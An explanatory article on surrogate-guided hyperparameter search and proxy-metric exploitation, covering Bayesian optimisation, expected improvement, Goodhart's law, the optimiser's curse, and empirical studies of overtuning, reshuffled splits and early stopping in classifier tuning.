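# Surrogate-guided hyperparameter search and the exploitation of proxy objectives in AI training

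## Surrogate-guided tuning and what its score leaves out

Hyperparameter optimisation is the automated choice of the settings that govern how a machine-learning system trains. Training adjusts a model's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. Hyperparameters are set before training and include the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), the number of layers and the mixture of training data. A complete set of hyperparameter values is called a configuration. Because full training runs are expensive, developers often fit a predictive model that needs little compute, called a surrogate, to the results of past runs and use its predictions to choose the next configuration.

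The search maximizes or minimizes a proxy metric, a number that stands in for a target objective the developers usually cannot measure directly. For example, validation loss stands in for a language model's usefulness, and simulated reward stands in for a robot's ability to walk. Proxy exploitation occurs when a search improves the score because of an error in the metric or the surrogate, without a matching improvement in the target objective.

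In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) tuned PETS, an algorithm that learns to predict how a simulated robot will move and plans its actions from those predictions. One task was HalfCheetah, a running figure in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with forward speed as the reward. Tuning raised the final reward about tenfold over settings chosen by human experts. But some of the tuned agents cartwheeled continuously instead of running, which was much faster than any running gait, and a few went so fast that the simulator stopped with a numerical overflow.

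None of the four search methods in that study fits a surrogate. Random search draws configurations at random. Hyperband does too, but gives most of them only a short trial and extends the promising ones. Population-based training runs many agents in parallel, regularly overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and perturbs the copied settings. Its five best agents reached an average reward of around 50,000. The fourth method, a variant of population-based training that can also return to earlier checkpoints, did not find the cartwheel when it tuned the planner's settings. Most of its agents ended up running normally, with rewards near 10,000. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the variant missed the cartwheel because cartwheeling starts with stumbling, and it kept replacing agents that stumbled. A flawed score and enough attempts can therefore produce this kind of failure without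 a surrogate.

It is not clear that this was a failure, since the paper presents the broken simulator as a measure of success. In the blog post *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*, four of the same researchers (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) call the solution exploitative but also see it as a sign that existing algorithms have unused potential. The favorable view has some merit, because the task rewards speed to the right and a cartwheel achieves it. The overflow is harder to defend, because at that point the score reflects a bug. The post also observes that the field had come to treat MuJoCo scores as a stand-in for real-world performance, and Zhang and colleagues tested only in simulation.

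### The search loop

In the benchmark from *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026), each configuration set 14 hyperparameters for a language model of about 50 million parameters. These included depth, from 4 to 24 layers; weight decay (a pull of the weights towards zero), from 0 to 0.5; four learning rates for different parts of the network; and a choice among six patterns of short-range and long-range attention. Each trial trained the model for five minutes on one GPU. The score was validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode a byte of text held out from training (lower is better).

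A surrogate-guided search over such a space runs as follows.

1. Run a few configurations, usually random ones, and score each.
2. Record every configuration together with its score.
3. Fit the surrogate to the record, so that it yields a prediction and an uncertainty for configurations that nobody has run.
4. Find the configuration that maximises the acquisition function, a rule that turns predictions and uncertainties into a single figure for how worthwhile a run would be.
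5. Run that configuration, add the result to the record, and return to step 3.

When the budget runs out, the developers keep the incumbent, the configuration with the best measured score so far. This procedure is usually called Bayesian optimisation.

Ferreira and colleagues' results give some idea of how much the surrogate helps. Every method started from a default configuration at about 0.991 bits per byte and had 24 hours of GPU time. Random search averaged 0.9873 over three repetitions, and 56% of its trials crashed because the model did not fit in memory. The tree-structured Parzen estimator, which uses past results to choose new trials, averaged 0.9768, and 11% of its trials crashed. Much of the benefit therefore came from learning which configurations to avoid.

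### Three surrogates

A Gaussian process treats the scores of any group of configurations as jointly normal, with a correlation that weakens as the configurations get further apart. After a run at a learning rate of 0.001, it predicts the score at 0.0011 with little uncertainty and the score at 0.1 with much more. Falkner, Klein and Hutter (2018), in *BOHB*, credit Gaussian processes with smooth and well-calibrated uncertainty estimates, meaning that the stated uncertainty matches how often and how far the predictions miss. They also note that the computation grows with the cube of the number of runs, that Gaussian processes have trouble with high-dimensional spaces, and that settings that are not plain numbers need special treatment.

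Random forests handle mixed settings better. A forest contains many decision trees, each grown on its own random resample of the record. A tree splits the space with yes-or-no questions (is the learning rate above 0.01? are there more than 12 layers?) until each region holds a few runs, then predicts the average score in that region. The forecast is the mean of the trees' predictions, and the spread of those predictions serves as the uncertainty. This uncertainty estimate is weakest beyond the edge of the data, where every tree repeats the value of its outermost region, so the spread can be small even for configurations unlike anything in the record.

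The tree-structured Parzen estimator models where good configurations lie instead of predicting their scores. It splits past runs into a good group, say the best eight of forty, and the rest. It then estimates two densities over the space of configurations, l(x) from the good runs and g(x) from the others. The next run uses the configuration x with the largest l(x)/g(x). If good runs are five times as dense as the others near a learning rate of 0.003, but only twice as dense near 0.001, then 0.003 is tried first. The computation needed to build the model grows only in proportion to the number of runs.

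### Expected improvement, with numbers

Falkner and colleagues give the most common acquisition function, expected improvement, in a form for scores where lower is better:

EI(x) = E[max(0, α − f(x))]

Here α is the best score observed so far, f(x) is the unknown true score of configuration x, and the expectation runs over the surrogate's uncertainty about f(x). A configuration that turns out worse than α counts as zero, since the developers would just keep the incumbent. If the surrogate's prediction is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, the expectation has a closed form:

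EI = (α − μ)·Φ(z) + s·φ(z), with z = (α − μ)/s

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and φ its density.

Suppose the incumbent classifier has an error rate of 10.0%. The surrogate predicts 9.8% for candidate A, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and 10.5% for candidate B, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Candidate A has z = 1, so its expected improvement is 0.2 × 0.841 + 0.2 × 0.242 = 0.22 points. Candidate B has z = −0.33, so its expected improvement is −0.5 × 0.369 + 1.5 × 0.377 = 0.38 points. The search runs B because its expected improvement is higher, even though A has an 84% chance of beating the incumbent and B will probably be worse. B might be much better than the incumbent, and a bad result uses up only one run.

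The choice depends heavily on the surrogate's uncertainty estimate. If the surrogate had put B's standard deviation at 0.5 points instead of 1.5, B's expected improvement would have fallen to 0.04 and the search would have tried A first. The search stays close to settings it has already tried when the surrogate underestimates its uncertainty, and explores unpromising regions when the surrogate overestimates it.

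### From the target objective to the prediction

Three steps separate what the developers want from the quantity that steers the search. Write G(x) for the value of configuration x on the target objective, and suppose for the moment that it sits on the same scale as the score, with higher better. Let f(x) be the proxy metric with all luck averaged out, y(x) the score that an actual run returned, and μ(x) the surrogate's prediction. For a configuration in the record,

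μ(x) − G(x) = (f(x) − G(x)) + (y(x) − f(x)) + (μ(x) − y(x))

The gap f − G is the error of specification, the amount by which the proxy metric would miss the target even if it were measured perfectly. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) describes a version of this error in the PETS family of algorithms. These algorithms train a predictive model to make accurate forecasts in the hope that this will lead to high reward, but accuracy and reward are often only weakly related. Zhang and colleagues trained 40 HalfCheetah agents and compared the predictive models of the five best with those of the five worst, testing each model on data its own agent had recently collected. The worst agents' models had the lower prediction loss, because those agents kept falling over and their models had learnt to predict little else. On data from other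 agents, the best agents' models had the lower loss. A search that minimised each agent's loss on its own data could therefore have selected an agent that keeps falling over.

The difference y − f comes from measurement, because a run depends on its random seed and a validation set is a finite sample. Falkner and colleagues model this as y(x) = f(x) + ε, where ε is a normal error with mean zero. Averaging reduces this noise. Zhang and colleagues averaged each configuration's three most recent trials, and noted that averaging over too few trials favors volatile settings while averaging over too many slows the search. Evaluations that use less compute than a full one add an error that averaging can't remove. Fidelity is how closely such an evaluation resembles the full one. In the same study, the ranking of configurations after short training often had a weak or even negative correlation with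 their ranking after longer training. Some of those correlations rest on only six configurations, so the individual figures mean little.

The remaining term, μ − y, is the surrogate's error. It arises when the surrogate smooths over jumps in the true scores or extrapolates beyond its data. For an untried configuration there is no y, and the surrogate's error then also includes any noise in the scores of neighbouring configurations.

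Repeating runs with new seeds reduces seed noise, and more runs in the right places improve the surrogate, but neither changes f − G. Theorems that bound how far a search ends up from the best configuration also concern only f. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) makes a similar distinction for training itself. It argues that even with a perfectly specified objective, a trained model misses the optimum because its architecture cannot represent the best function (approximation error), its data are finite (estimation error), and training stops short (optimisation error). Misspecification of the objective adds to these errors. Hyperparameter search is largely an attempt to reduce the approximation and optimisation errors, but it relies on a finite validation set, which introduces estimation error of its own.

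### Goodhart's law in four forms

The search picks configurations because their predicted scores are good, so it tends to pick ones that these errors make look better than they are. If it picked at random, the errors would be a nuisance but would often cancel out. The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms that cause this, and all four occur in tuning.

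Regressional Goodhart requires only noise. If the measure is the goal plus a random error, M = G + noise, then selecting for high M also selects for high noise, so the winner's true value is predictably lower than its score. The standard case in tuning is choosing the best of many configurations on a small validation set. Manheim and Garrabrant call this form unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents that are part of their own environment, describes it as the easiest form to beat, by Bayesian reasoning. These claims are compatible, because developers can use Bayes' rule to work out how much to discount a winning score, but the noise stays in the measure. The effect also depends on how the error is distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that long-tailed discrepancies can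 make further optimisation harmful to the goal and not merely useless.

Extremal Goodhart arises when selection pushes into a region where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant split it in two. Under "model insufficiency", somebody has approximated the relation from ordinary cases and the approximation fails further out. A surrogate fitted to learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.001 may find that higher has always been better and recommend 0.05, where training diverges. Under "change in regime", the relation itself differs beyond some threshold a:

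G = M + x if M ≤ a, and G = M + y if M > a

HalfCheetah is an example of extremal Goodhart. Higher reward corresponds to better running only up to some speed. Beyond that, the agent earns more reward by cartwheeling faster, which eventually causes an arithmetic overflow. *Embedded Agency* describes this form as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

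In the causal form, an intervention breaks the correlation between the proxy and the goal. Suppose developers notice, over many past runs, that the loss after 1,000 steps predicts the loss after 100,000, because better architectures learn faster throughout. They adopt the early loss as their proxy metric and add the learning-rate schedule to the search. A schedule that cuts the learning rate almost to zero by step 1,000 lowers the early loss directly, since smaller weight updates let the weights settle, but it leaves the model hardly able to learn in the remaining 99,000 steps. The correlation in the old runs was real, but it held only as long as nobody changed a setting that affects the early loss in some other way.

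Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with goals of its own. For example, a data vendor might know which benchmark a developer uses to choose data mixtures and add close paraphrases of the benchmark's questions to its product. A search over mixtures would then give that vendor's data more and more weight. The search would be working as designed, but the vendor would have chosen where its errors lie. A Gaussian process has no goals, so in classical tuning the adversary has to be a person or firm outside the loop.

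### The optimiser's curse

The regressional form is simple enough to calculate. Take 100 configurations that are all equally good, each with a true accuracy of exactly 90%, and score each one on its own fresh sample of 1,000 examples. The standard error of one score is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) = 0.0095, or 0.95 percentage points

The expected maximum of 100 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.51, so the best of the 100 scores should be near 90 + 2.51 × 0.95 = 92.4%, even though nothing has improved. A fresh evaluation on data not used in the search would give 90% on average, 2.4 points lower.

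The inflation grows slowly with the number of configurations tried. The expected best score is about 91.5% for 10 configurations and 93.1% for 1,000. The inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of validation examples, so four times as many examples halve it.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, named the effect in decision analysis, where firms rank projects by estimated value. They showed that whoever picks the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment even if every estimate is unbiased. With three options of equal true value and independent normal errors with a standard deviation of one, the winning estimate is 0.85 too high on average. Real differences between the options weaken the curse, because more of the winner's lead is then real, but by less than the paper first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's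 Curse"*, traced an error in their simulation. The expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, for true values spaced one standard deviation apart, and it is still 0.21 for values spaced two apart.

In a surrogate-guided search, the inflated score also affects which candidates the search tries next, because expected improvement in the form above compares each candidate with the best observed score. Suppose the incumbent's observed error rate is 7.6% by luck, while its true rate is 10%. A candidate with a predicted rate of 9.0% and a standard deviation of 0.5 points then has an expected improvement of less than 0.001 points, so the search passes over it. Measured against the incumbent's true rate, its expected improvement would be 1.0 points.

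### One validation set for every configuration

Developers seldom draw fresh examples for each configuration. They score all of them on the same validation set, which changes the arithmetic. Two classifiers with 90% accuracy and independent mistakes would disagree about which of them is right on 18% of examples. Similar models tend to fail on the same hard examples. Suppose that any two of the 100 configurations disagree on only 4.5%; then their scores have a correlation ρ of 0.75. The error in each score now has a part that all configurations share, because the set as a whole is a little too easy or too hard, and a part of its own. Only the second part can separate the winner from the rest, so the expected best score becomes

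90 + 2.51 × 0.95 × √(1 − ρ) = 91.2%

This halves the inflation from selection. It also makes comparisons fairer, since every configuration is tested on the same questions. The shared part remains, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points here. Because it moves all the scores together, comparing them will not reveal it.

Scoring every configuration on the same examples can also lead the search to exploit sampling error. Similar configurations produce similar models, which make similar lucky guesses on those examples, so the error in their scores varies fairly smoothly with the configuration. If each configuration had its own examples, the errors would be unrelated and the surrogate could not learn a pattern from them. With shared examples, the surrogate cannot distinguish the error from true quality, and the search can move step by step toward configurations whose scores are inflated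 by chance. In the worse cases, a later incumbent does worse on test data than an earlier one, which is the definition of overtuning.

### How much of a winning score to believe

In practice configurations do differ in quality, and then a high score is partly luck and partly merit. Suppose that true accuracies θ across the candidates follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ², and that each score y equals θ plus independent normal noise with variance σ². The expected true accuracy of a configuration, given its score, is

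E[θ | y] = m + (τ² / (τ² + σ²)) · (y − m)

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls each score towards the average. The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences. If all configurations are equally good, τ² and the fraction are both zero, and the formula gives 90% for the top-scoring configuration in the first example. If the real differences and the noise both have a standard deviation of 0.95 points, the fraction is one half. The best of 100 scores should then be near 93.4%, and the best guess at that configuration's true accuracy is 91.7%. Developers can estimate m from the average of the scores, and τ² by subtracting the known noise variance σ² from the variance of the scores.

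Shrinkage corrects the forecast without changing the ranking when the noise is equal for every configuration, but it can change which configuration ranks first when the noise is unequal. With m still at 90% and the real spread at 0.95 points, a score of 94% on 200 examples shrinks to about 90.7%, while a score of 93% on 5,000 examples shrinks only to 92.5%.

A shrinkage estimate is only as good as the assumed distribution of true quality. Mudd and colleagues (2026) address the same problem for experiments at Meta Platforms in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*. They warn that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the choice of prior, and arguably more so after selection, so they give each experiment its own shrinkage factor. They report that this reduces bias even when the modelling assumptions are substantially wrong. Tuning has a similar difficulty, because the configurations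 that a surrogate proposes late in a search come from a different population than the random ones at the start. A single m and τ² for all of them will shrink the late ones too hard. A Gaussian process with a noise term is more refined, since it pulls each score towards what the neighbouring runs suggest. Whether that is an improvement depends on the neighbours' errors being independent, and on a shared validation set they are not.

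The discussion so far concerns y − f, the part of a measured score that is due to luck. The cartwheeling cheetah's reward was several times that of a good run, a gap far too large for luck to explain, and shrinkage would have barely reduced it. When Zhang and colleagues reran the best HalfCheetah settings with new random seeds, the simulator overflowed again.

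## Tuning classifiers against a validation set

Chance errors in a score are easiest to study in classifiers for tabular data, such as a model that predicts from a bank's records which customers will default. The target objective is a low error rate on new cases from the same source. The validation error estimates this rate, so the error of specification is close to zero. Training also takes little enough computation that researchers can repeat a search many times and check each result on a large test set not used in the search.

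The concern dates back to 1995, when Quinlan and Cameron-Jones described "oversearching", in which a wider search for classification rules finds rules that do worse on new data. The best-known analysis is by Cawley and Talbot (2010). Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, report that validation performance improved in Cawley and Talbot's synthetic experiments while test performance fell. Cawley and Talbot's evidence from real data was thinner and came mainly from a flexible kernel method, with a separate width for each input feature, that could beat a simpler version on validation data but lose to it on test data. They did not define a measure of the damage, and Schneider and colleagues set out to define one.

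### Overtuning and meta-overfitting

Let val(t) be the validation error of the incumbent after t trials, and test(t) the true error of that same incumbent, which a large test set can estimate. Lower is better for both. Schneider and colleagues define

overtuning = test(t) − min test(s), with the minimum over all incumbents up to t

relative overtuning = overtuning / (test(1) − min test(s))

meta-overfitting = test(t) − val(t)

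Suppose a search has three incumbents in turn, with validation errors of 0.18, 0.15 and 0.13 and test errors of 0.20, 0.16 and 0.17. Overtuning is the final test error minus the lowest test error, or 0.17 − 0.16 = 0.01. The largest improvement in test error over the first incumbent was 0.04, so relative overtuning is 0.01 / 0.04 = 0.25, which means the search lost a quarter of that improvement. Meta-overfitting is the final incumbent's test error minus its validation error, or 0.17 − 0.13 = 0.04. The developers would see only the validation errors, which fall at every step.

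A relative overtuning of 1 means the whole gain has been lost, and anything above 1 means the final configuration is worse than the first one. Overtuning counts only configurations that were incumbents at some point. Test regret compares the final incumbent with every configuration tried. If the search in the example had also tried a configuration with a test error of 0.15 and rejected it because of an unlucky validation score, test regret would be 0.02 while overtuning stayed at 0.01.

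Meta-overfitting can be large without any overtuning. If every validation error were 0.03 too low, the search would still rank the configurations correctly and pick the best one. Overtuning requires the underestimate to differ between incumbents, so that a later one looks better but is worse. Schneider and colleagues therefore treat overtuning as the real problem, since tuning uses validation errors only to rank configurations. This is reasonable for choosing a configuration, but meta-overfitting is the relevant problem for anyone who reports the winning validation score as an estimate of future performance.

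Neither form of overtuning measures which of two searches produced the better classifier. A search that tries one configuration and stops has zero overtuning by definition, even if its test error is 0.35. A search of ten configurations that ends with a test error of 0.22, after an earlier incumbent had reached 0.20, has overtuning of 0.02, but its classifier is far better. Relative overtuning can also be large when there was little to gain. If the best incumbent improved on the first by only 0.002, a later increase in test error of 0.002 counts as losing the entire improvement.

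### How common it is

Schneider and colleagues applied these measures to seven published collections of tuning runs that recorded both validation and test results. About 60% of the runs showed no overtuning, and 70% had a relative overtuning below 0.1. In about 10% it exceeded 1, meaning the search ended with a worse configuration than the one it started from.

Those shares leave out 38.5% of the runs. Relative overtuning divides by the best improvement over the first configuration, so the ratio becomes unstable or undefined when that improvement is close to zero. The analysis therefore dropped every run where the improvement was below 0.001. Ten percent of the remaining 61.5% is about 6% of all runs. The true share of searches that ended worse than they began is probably higher, because the dropped runs include any where the first configuration was the best incumbent and the search then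 moved away from it.

The pooled shares also hide large differences between the collections. In TabRepo and in the runs that Nagler and colleagues had generated for a study of validation splits, more than half of the runs showed overtuning and more than 15% lost all the gains from tuning. FCNet, which covers small neural networks on four regression datasets, showed almost none, even though each search covered 62,208 configurations. Overtuning was also minimal in PD1, which includes large image and language networks. These two collections barely affect the pooled figure because, before any exclusions, FCNet contributes 16 runs and PD1 contributes 36, compared with 14,400 from Nagler and colleagues. The 10% is therefore mostly a result about modest tabular datasets and should not be generalized to large-scale deep learning.

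### Data size, resampling, metric and learner

The 14,400 runs come from a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of factor levels. In *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization*, Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024) took ten binary classification datasets and drew samples of 500, 1,000 or 5,000 examples for training and validation combined. Another 5,000 examples from each dataset formed the test set. Each run tried 500 random configurations, and the team repeated every combination ten times.

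The four learners were Elastic Net (a regularised linear model), a funnel-shaped neural network, and XGBoost and CatBoost, which both build ensembles of decision trees. The three metrics were accuracy, the share of correct answers; ROC AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; and log loss, which penalises a model for assigning a low probability to the right answer.

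The experiment also compared four ways of estimating the error. Holdout validation trains on 80% of the data and scores on the other 20%. Five-fold cross-validation splits the data into five parts, trains a model on each set of four, scores it on the remaining part, and averages the five scores. The other two methods used five separate holdout splits and five repetitions of five-fold cross-validation.

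Schneider and colleagues fitted one statistical model to the odds that a run shows any overtuning and another to the logarithm of relative overtuning in the runs that showed some. The table converts their coefficients into multipliers relative to a baseline of Elastic Net with accuracy as the metric, a single holdout split and 500 examples.

| Change | Odds of any overtuning | Relative overtuning where present |
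|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples instead of 500 | × 0.76 | × 0.88 |
| 5,000 examples instead of 500 | × 0.53 | × 0.66 |
| Five holdout splits instead of one | × 0.77 | × 0.73 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | × 0.75 | × 0.73 |
| Five-fold cross-validation, five times | × 0.62 | × 0.61 |
| ROC AUC instead of accuracy | × 2.1 | × 0.80 |
| Log loss instead of accuracy | × 1.2 | × 0.46 |
| Neural network instead of Elastic Net | × 3.3 | × 3.4 |
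| XGBoost instead of Elastic Net | × 3.8 | × 8.8 |
| CatBoost instead of Elastic Net | × 5.0 | × 15 |

More data and more thorough resampling both help, as expected from sampling error. With 500 examples, a single holdout split leaves 100 for validation, and the standard error of a 90% accuracy is 3 percentage points. With 5,000 examples and the same 20% split, it is 0.95 points.

The effect of the metric is less clear. Log loss makes overtuning slightly more likely than accuracy does, but cuts its relative size by more than half. One plausible reason is that accuracy depends only on whether each answer is right, while log loss also depends on how wrong it is. With log loss, small differences between configurations therefore usually produce small differences in the score rather than ties or jumps.

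The multipliers for the learners are large, probably in part because relative overtuning is measured as a fraction of the gain from tuning. A learner that performs well at almost any setting gains little from tuning, so even a small drop in performance is a large fraction of that gain. The order of the learners changes under test regret, which is an absolute measure. Compared with Elastic Net, final regret was 0.012 higher for the neural network, 0.007 higher for CatBoost and 0.004 higher for XGBoost. The ranking also does not hold in other collections. In two of them, the tree ensembles were among the most robust learners and the neural networks were among the least robust.

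A longer search makes overtuning more likely at first. The fitted odds rise to about 2.4 times their starting value at around 380 trials and then dip slightly. A quadratic curve has to turn somewhere, so the dip is weak evidence of a real decline, and a plateau is the safer reading. One reason for a plateau is that a random search changes its incumbent less often as it goes on, which leaves fewer opportunities for a bad change.

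None of this depends on the p-values, which are tiny throughout. Schneider and colleagues warn that in samples this large even negligible effects are statistically significant, and they describe the analysis as exploratory. The standard errors are probably too small, because the models treat many points along each search as separate observations and account only for differences between datasets and between seeds. The models also have no interaction terms, so the multipliers are averages over quite different situations.

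### Does the surrogate help or harm?

A surrogate fitted to scores from a shared validation set can learn that set's quirks along with true quality. *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn, 2025) calls the result adaptive overfitting. It distinguishes this from selection-based overfitting, in which the best of many noisy scores is inflated, as also happens in random search.

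To isolate the effect of adapting to validation scores, they measured the gap between validation and test performance for every configuration proposed at a given step, whether or not it became the best so far, and averaged it over 100 repetitions. Random search does not use the scores to propose configurations, so its average gap should stay near zero throughout. If the gap grows during a guided search, the validation scores must be shaping the proposals in a way that does not carry over to new data.

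The experiment compared random search with SMAC3, a Bayesian optimisation package whose surrogate is usually a random forest, on 64 datasets. Each search ran 250 trials and chose among whole pipelines, including 17 types of classifier. On Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, the configurations that SMAC3 proposed early on showed no average gap between validation and test scores. Those it proposed at the end scored about 0.8 percentage points better on the holdout set than on test data, or 0.5 points better with ten-fold cross-validation. This upward trend in the gap was statistically significant on 25 of 29 binary datasets and 16 of 19 with more than two classes, but on only 3 of 16 regression datasets. Schröder and colleagues call the resilience of the regression datasets surprising.

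The selected configurations had larger gaps because they combine both effects. SMAC3's final incumbents did 3.3 points worse on test data than on validation data for binary classification, and 2.9 points worse for multiclass classification. A larger validation set shrank the gap faster for random search than for SMAC3. On Adult, SMAC3's gap was 1.1 times that of random search with 100 validation examples and 3.3 times with 5,000. The second ratio makes SMAC3's gap seem worse than it is, because random search's gap had also shrunk. SMAC3 still found better configurations than random search throughout, as measured on test data.

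Schneider and colleagues made a similar comparison that included SMAC3 and HEBO, a package built on a Gaussian process, with 250 trials per run and ROC AUC as the metric. Compared with random search, the odds of any overtuning were about 9% higher under HEBO and 21% higher under SMAC3. When overtuning occurred, its relative size was 26% smaller under HEBO and 23% smaller under SMAC3. HEBO reduced final test regret by 0.002, while SMAC3's reduction of 0.0003 could easily be due to chance.

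The two studies seem to disagree about whether the surrogate makes matters worse because they measure different things. Suppose random search ends with 88.0% on validation data and 86.0% on test data, while Bayesian optimisation ends with 89.5% and 86.5%. The gap is larger under Bayesian optimisation, at 3.0 points rather than 2.0, but the classifier is half a point better on test data. Overtuning occurs when an earlier incumbent would have done better on test data than the final one, which cannot be determined from the size of the gap. Schneider and colleagues' data also show the pattern that Schröder and colleagues report, since meta-overfitting was 0.004 higher under SMAC3 than under random search. HEBO's increase was smaller and not statistically significant.

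It also makes sense that a guided search overtunes more often but less severely. It probably changes its incumbent more often, and each change could be a mistake. But its later trials cluster among good configurations, so picking the wrong one does little harm. Schneider and colleagues also suggest that the surrogate smooths over some of the noise in the scores. Part of the reduction may be an artefact, because relative overtuning is measured as a fraction of the gain, and a search that gains more has a smaller ratio for the same absolute overtuning.

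Schneider and colleagues read HEBO's lower test regret as a sign that it finds configurations that generalise better. Test regret alone cannot establish this, because it compares the configuration a search selects with the best one that search tried, and different searches try different configurations. They make the same point in their appendix about searches that follow different paths. Nagler and colleagues compared test performance directly and found that HEBO and SMAC3 generally beat random search. On this evidence, the surrogate is worth using to tune classifiers, but it makes the winning validation score a poorer forecast of how the classifier will do on new data.

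### Repeated cross-validation and reshuffled splits

Repeated cross-validation is the most dependable remedy in these studies. Compared with one holdout split, it lowers the odds of overtuning by 38%, its relative size by 39%, and test regret, but it needs 25 model fits per configuration instead of one. Cross-validation does not remove the problem. In Schröder and colleagues' tests on four binary datasets, the configurations that SMAC3 selected with ten-fold cross-validation still did 1.8 points worse on test data on average.

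With reshuffling, the developers draw a new split of the data for each configuration, which takes almost no extra work. This goes against the usual advice, which is to keep the split fixed so that all configurations are evaluated on the same examples.

Nagler and colleagues explain why reshuffling can work anyway. They model a configuration's validation score as its true loss plus a random error. A factor τ² scales the correlation between the errors of two configurations. With a fixed split, τ² is 1. With reshuffled holdout, it equals the fraction of the data used for validation, here 0.2, because two random fifths of a dataset have on average a fifth of their examples in common. With cross-validation, τ² stays at 1 even after reshuffling, because every example is used for validation exactly once regardless of how the folds are drawn, so reshuffling should barely affect cross-validation in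 large samples.

Their main theorem bounds how much worse the chosen configuration is, on average, than the best one available:

expected regret ≤ σ√d · [8 + B(τ) − A(τ)]

Here σ measures the noise and d is the number of hyperparameters. B reflects the risk of selecting a poor configuration far from the optimum by luck, and A reflects the chance of selecting a good one close to the optimum by luck. Both grow when reshuffling weakens the correlation between errors, so reshuffling can help or hurt overall. The constants come from a worst-case analysis and are too loose for numerical predictions, but the analysis is useful qualitatively. Reshuffling should help when the loss is nearly flat around the optimum and neighbouring configurations have only weakly correlated errors. It should hurt when the optimum is sharp or the errors are strongly correlated. Simulations with 10,000 repetitions per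 setting agreed with these predictions.

Reshuffling the split for each configuration hedges against an unlucky split. A fixed split may happen to favor a whole region of mediocre configurations over the region around the optimum, so that all the good configurations score worse together. With reshuffling, chance affects each configuration's score largely independently, so at least one good configuration is likely to score well.

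In the experiments, reshuffled holdout often matched ordinary five-fold cross-validation on test performance with a fifth of the model fits. Schneider and colleagues found that reshuffling worked best for holdout with ROC AUC, where it reduced the odds of overtuning by 23%, the relative size of overtuning by 24%, and final test regret by 0.006. Meta-overfitting rose by 0.055 in the same runs, as expected, because the winning score is less inflated when all configurations share a validation set. A team that reshuffles should therefore trust its choice of configuration more, but expect the winning validation score to be more inflated.

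Averaged over all metrics and resampling schemes, reshuffling raised the odds and the size of overtuning by about 5% each and left test regret unchanged. With log loss and small samples, it usually made the final classifier worse. Nagler and colleagues link this to highly sensitive losses violating an assumption in their theory, and they leave open whether a less naive version of reshuffling would fix the problem.

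They also found that HEBO, SMAC3 and random search all benefited strongly from reshuffled holdout, and that the differences between them narrowed. With a small dataset and a single holdout split, whether to reshuffle may matter more than which search method to use.

### Stopping the search early

If long searches lead to overtuning, stopping sooner might prevent it. In *Overfitting in Bayesian Optimization*, Makarova, Shen and colleagues (2021) tuned a linear model, a random forest and XGBoost on 19 small datasets. On one dataset, the linear model's average test error rose during the search while its validation error fell, even with ten-fold cross-validation. The other two learners showed less of this. Makarova and colleagues suspect that the cause is a weak correlation between validation and test errors across configurations, and this correlation was visibly weaker for the linear model.

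Their argument for stopping appears in a later manuscript, Makarova, Shen and colleagues (2021), *Automatic Termination for Hyperparameter Optimization*. If ε is the largest error of the validation estimate for any configuration, and r is the amount by which the incumbent's validation score still falls short of the best achievable one, then

true shortfall of the incumbent ≤ 2ε + r

If ε is 1 percentage point, reducing r from 0.5 points to zero lowers the bound only from 2.5 to 2 points. Once r is smaller than the statistical error, further search does little to lower the bound.

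Neither quantity is known, so the rule estimates both. For r it uses the surrogate, taking the most pessimistic plausible score of the best configuration tried and subtracting the most optimistic plausible score anywhere in the space. For ε it uses the spread of the incumbent's scores across the folds. With k folds of equal size,

variance of the cross-validation estimate ≈ (1/k + 1/(k − 1)) · s²

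where s² is the variance between folds and 1/(k − 1) is the ratio of validation to training examples. Ten folds give a factor of about 0.21. If the fold scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the search stops when the surrogate leaves room for less than about 0.9 points of improvement.

In Makarova and colleagues' workshop experiments, with a budget of 200 trials, the rule saved 29% of the computing time for the linear model, 32% for the random forest and 15% for XGBoost. Test error changed by less than 0.5% in relative terms for each model, and improved only for the linear model. More than half of the searches never triggered the rule. A cruder rule that stops after 50 trials without finding a better configuration saved about 41% of the time, but left test error 1.1% higher for the random forest and 1.6% higher for XGBoost.

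The rule depends on the surrogate's calibration, because an overconfident surrogate will underestimate what is left to gain. Makarova and colleagues checked this on benchmarks where the true optimum is known, using fixed thresholds instead of the cross-validation estimate. At a threshold of 0.01, 41 of 200 searches stopped while the real shortfall was still above that threshold. At 0.0001, 12 of 112 did.

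Schneider and colleagues added the early-stopping rule to HEBO, using five-fold cross-validation with ROC AUC as the metric. The odds of overtuning fell by 42% and its relative size by 24%, but the final classifier was worse with early stopping almost as often as it was better. A shorter search has fewer chances to overtune, but it also misses some real improvements. The rule is worth using to save computation, but it does not reliably produce better classifiers.

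### Choosing the incumbent differently

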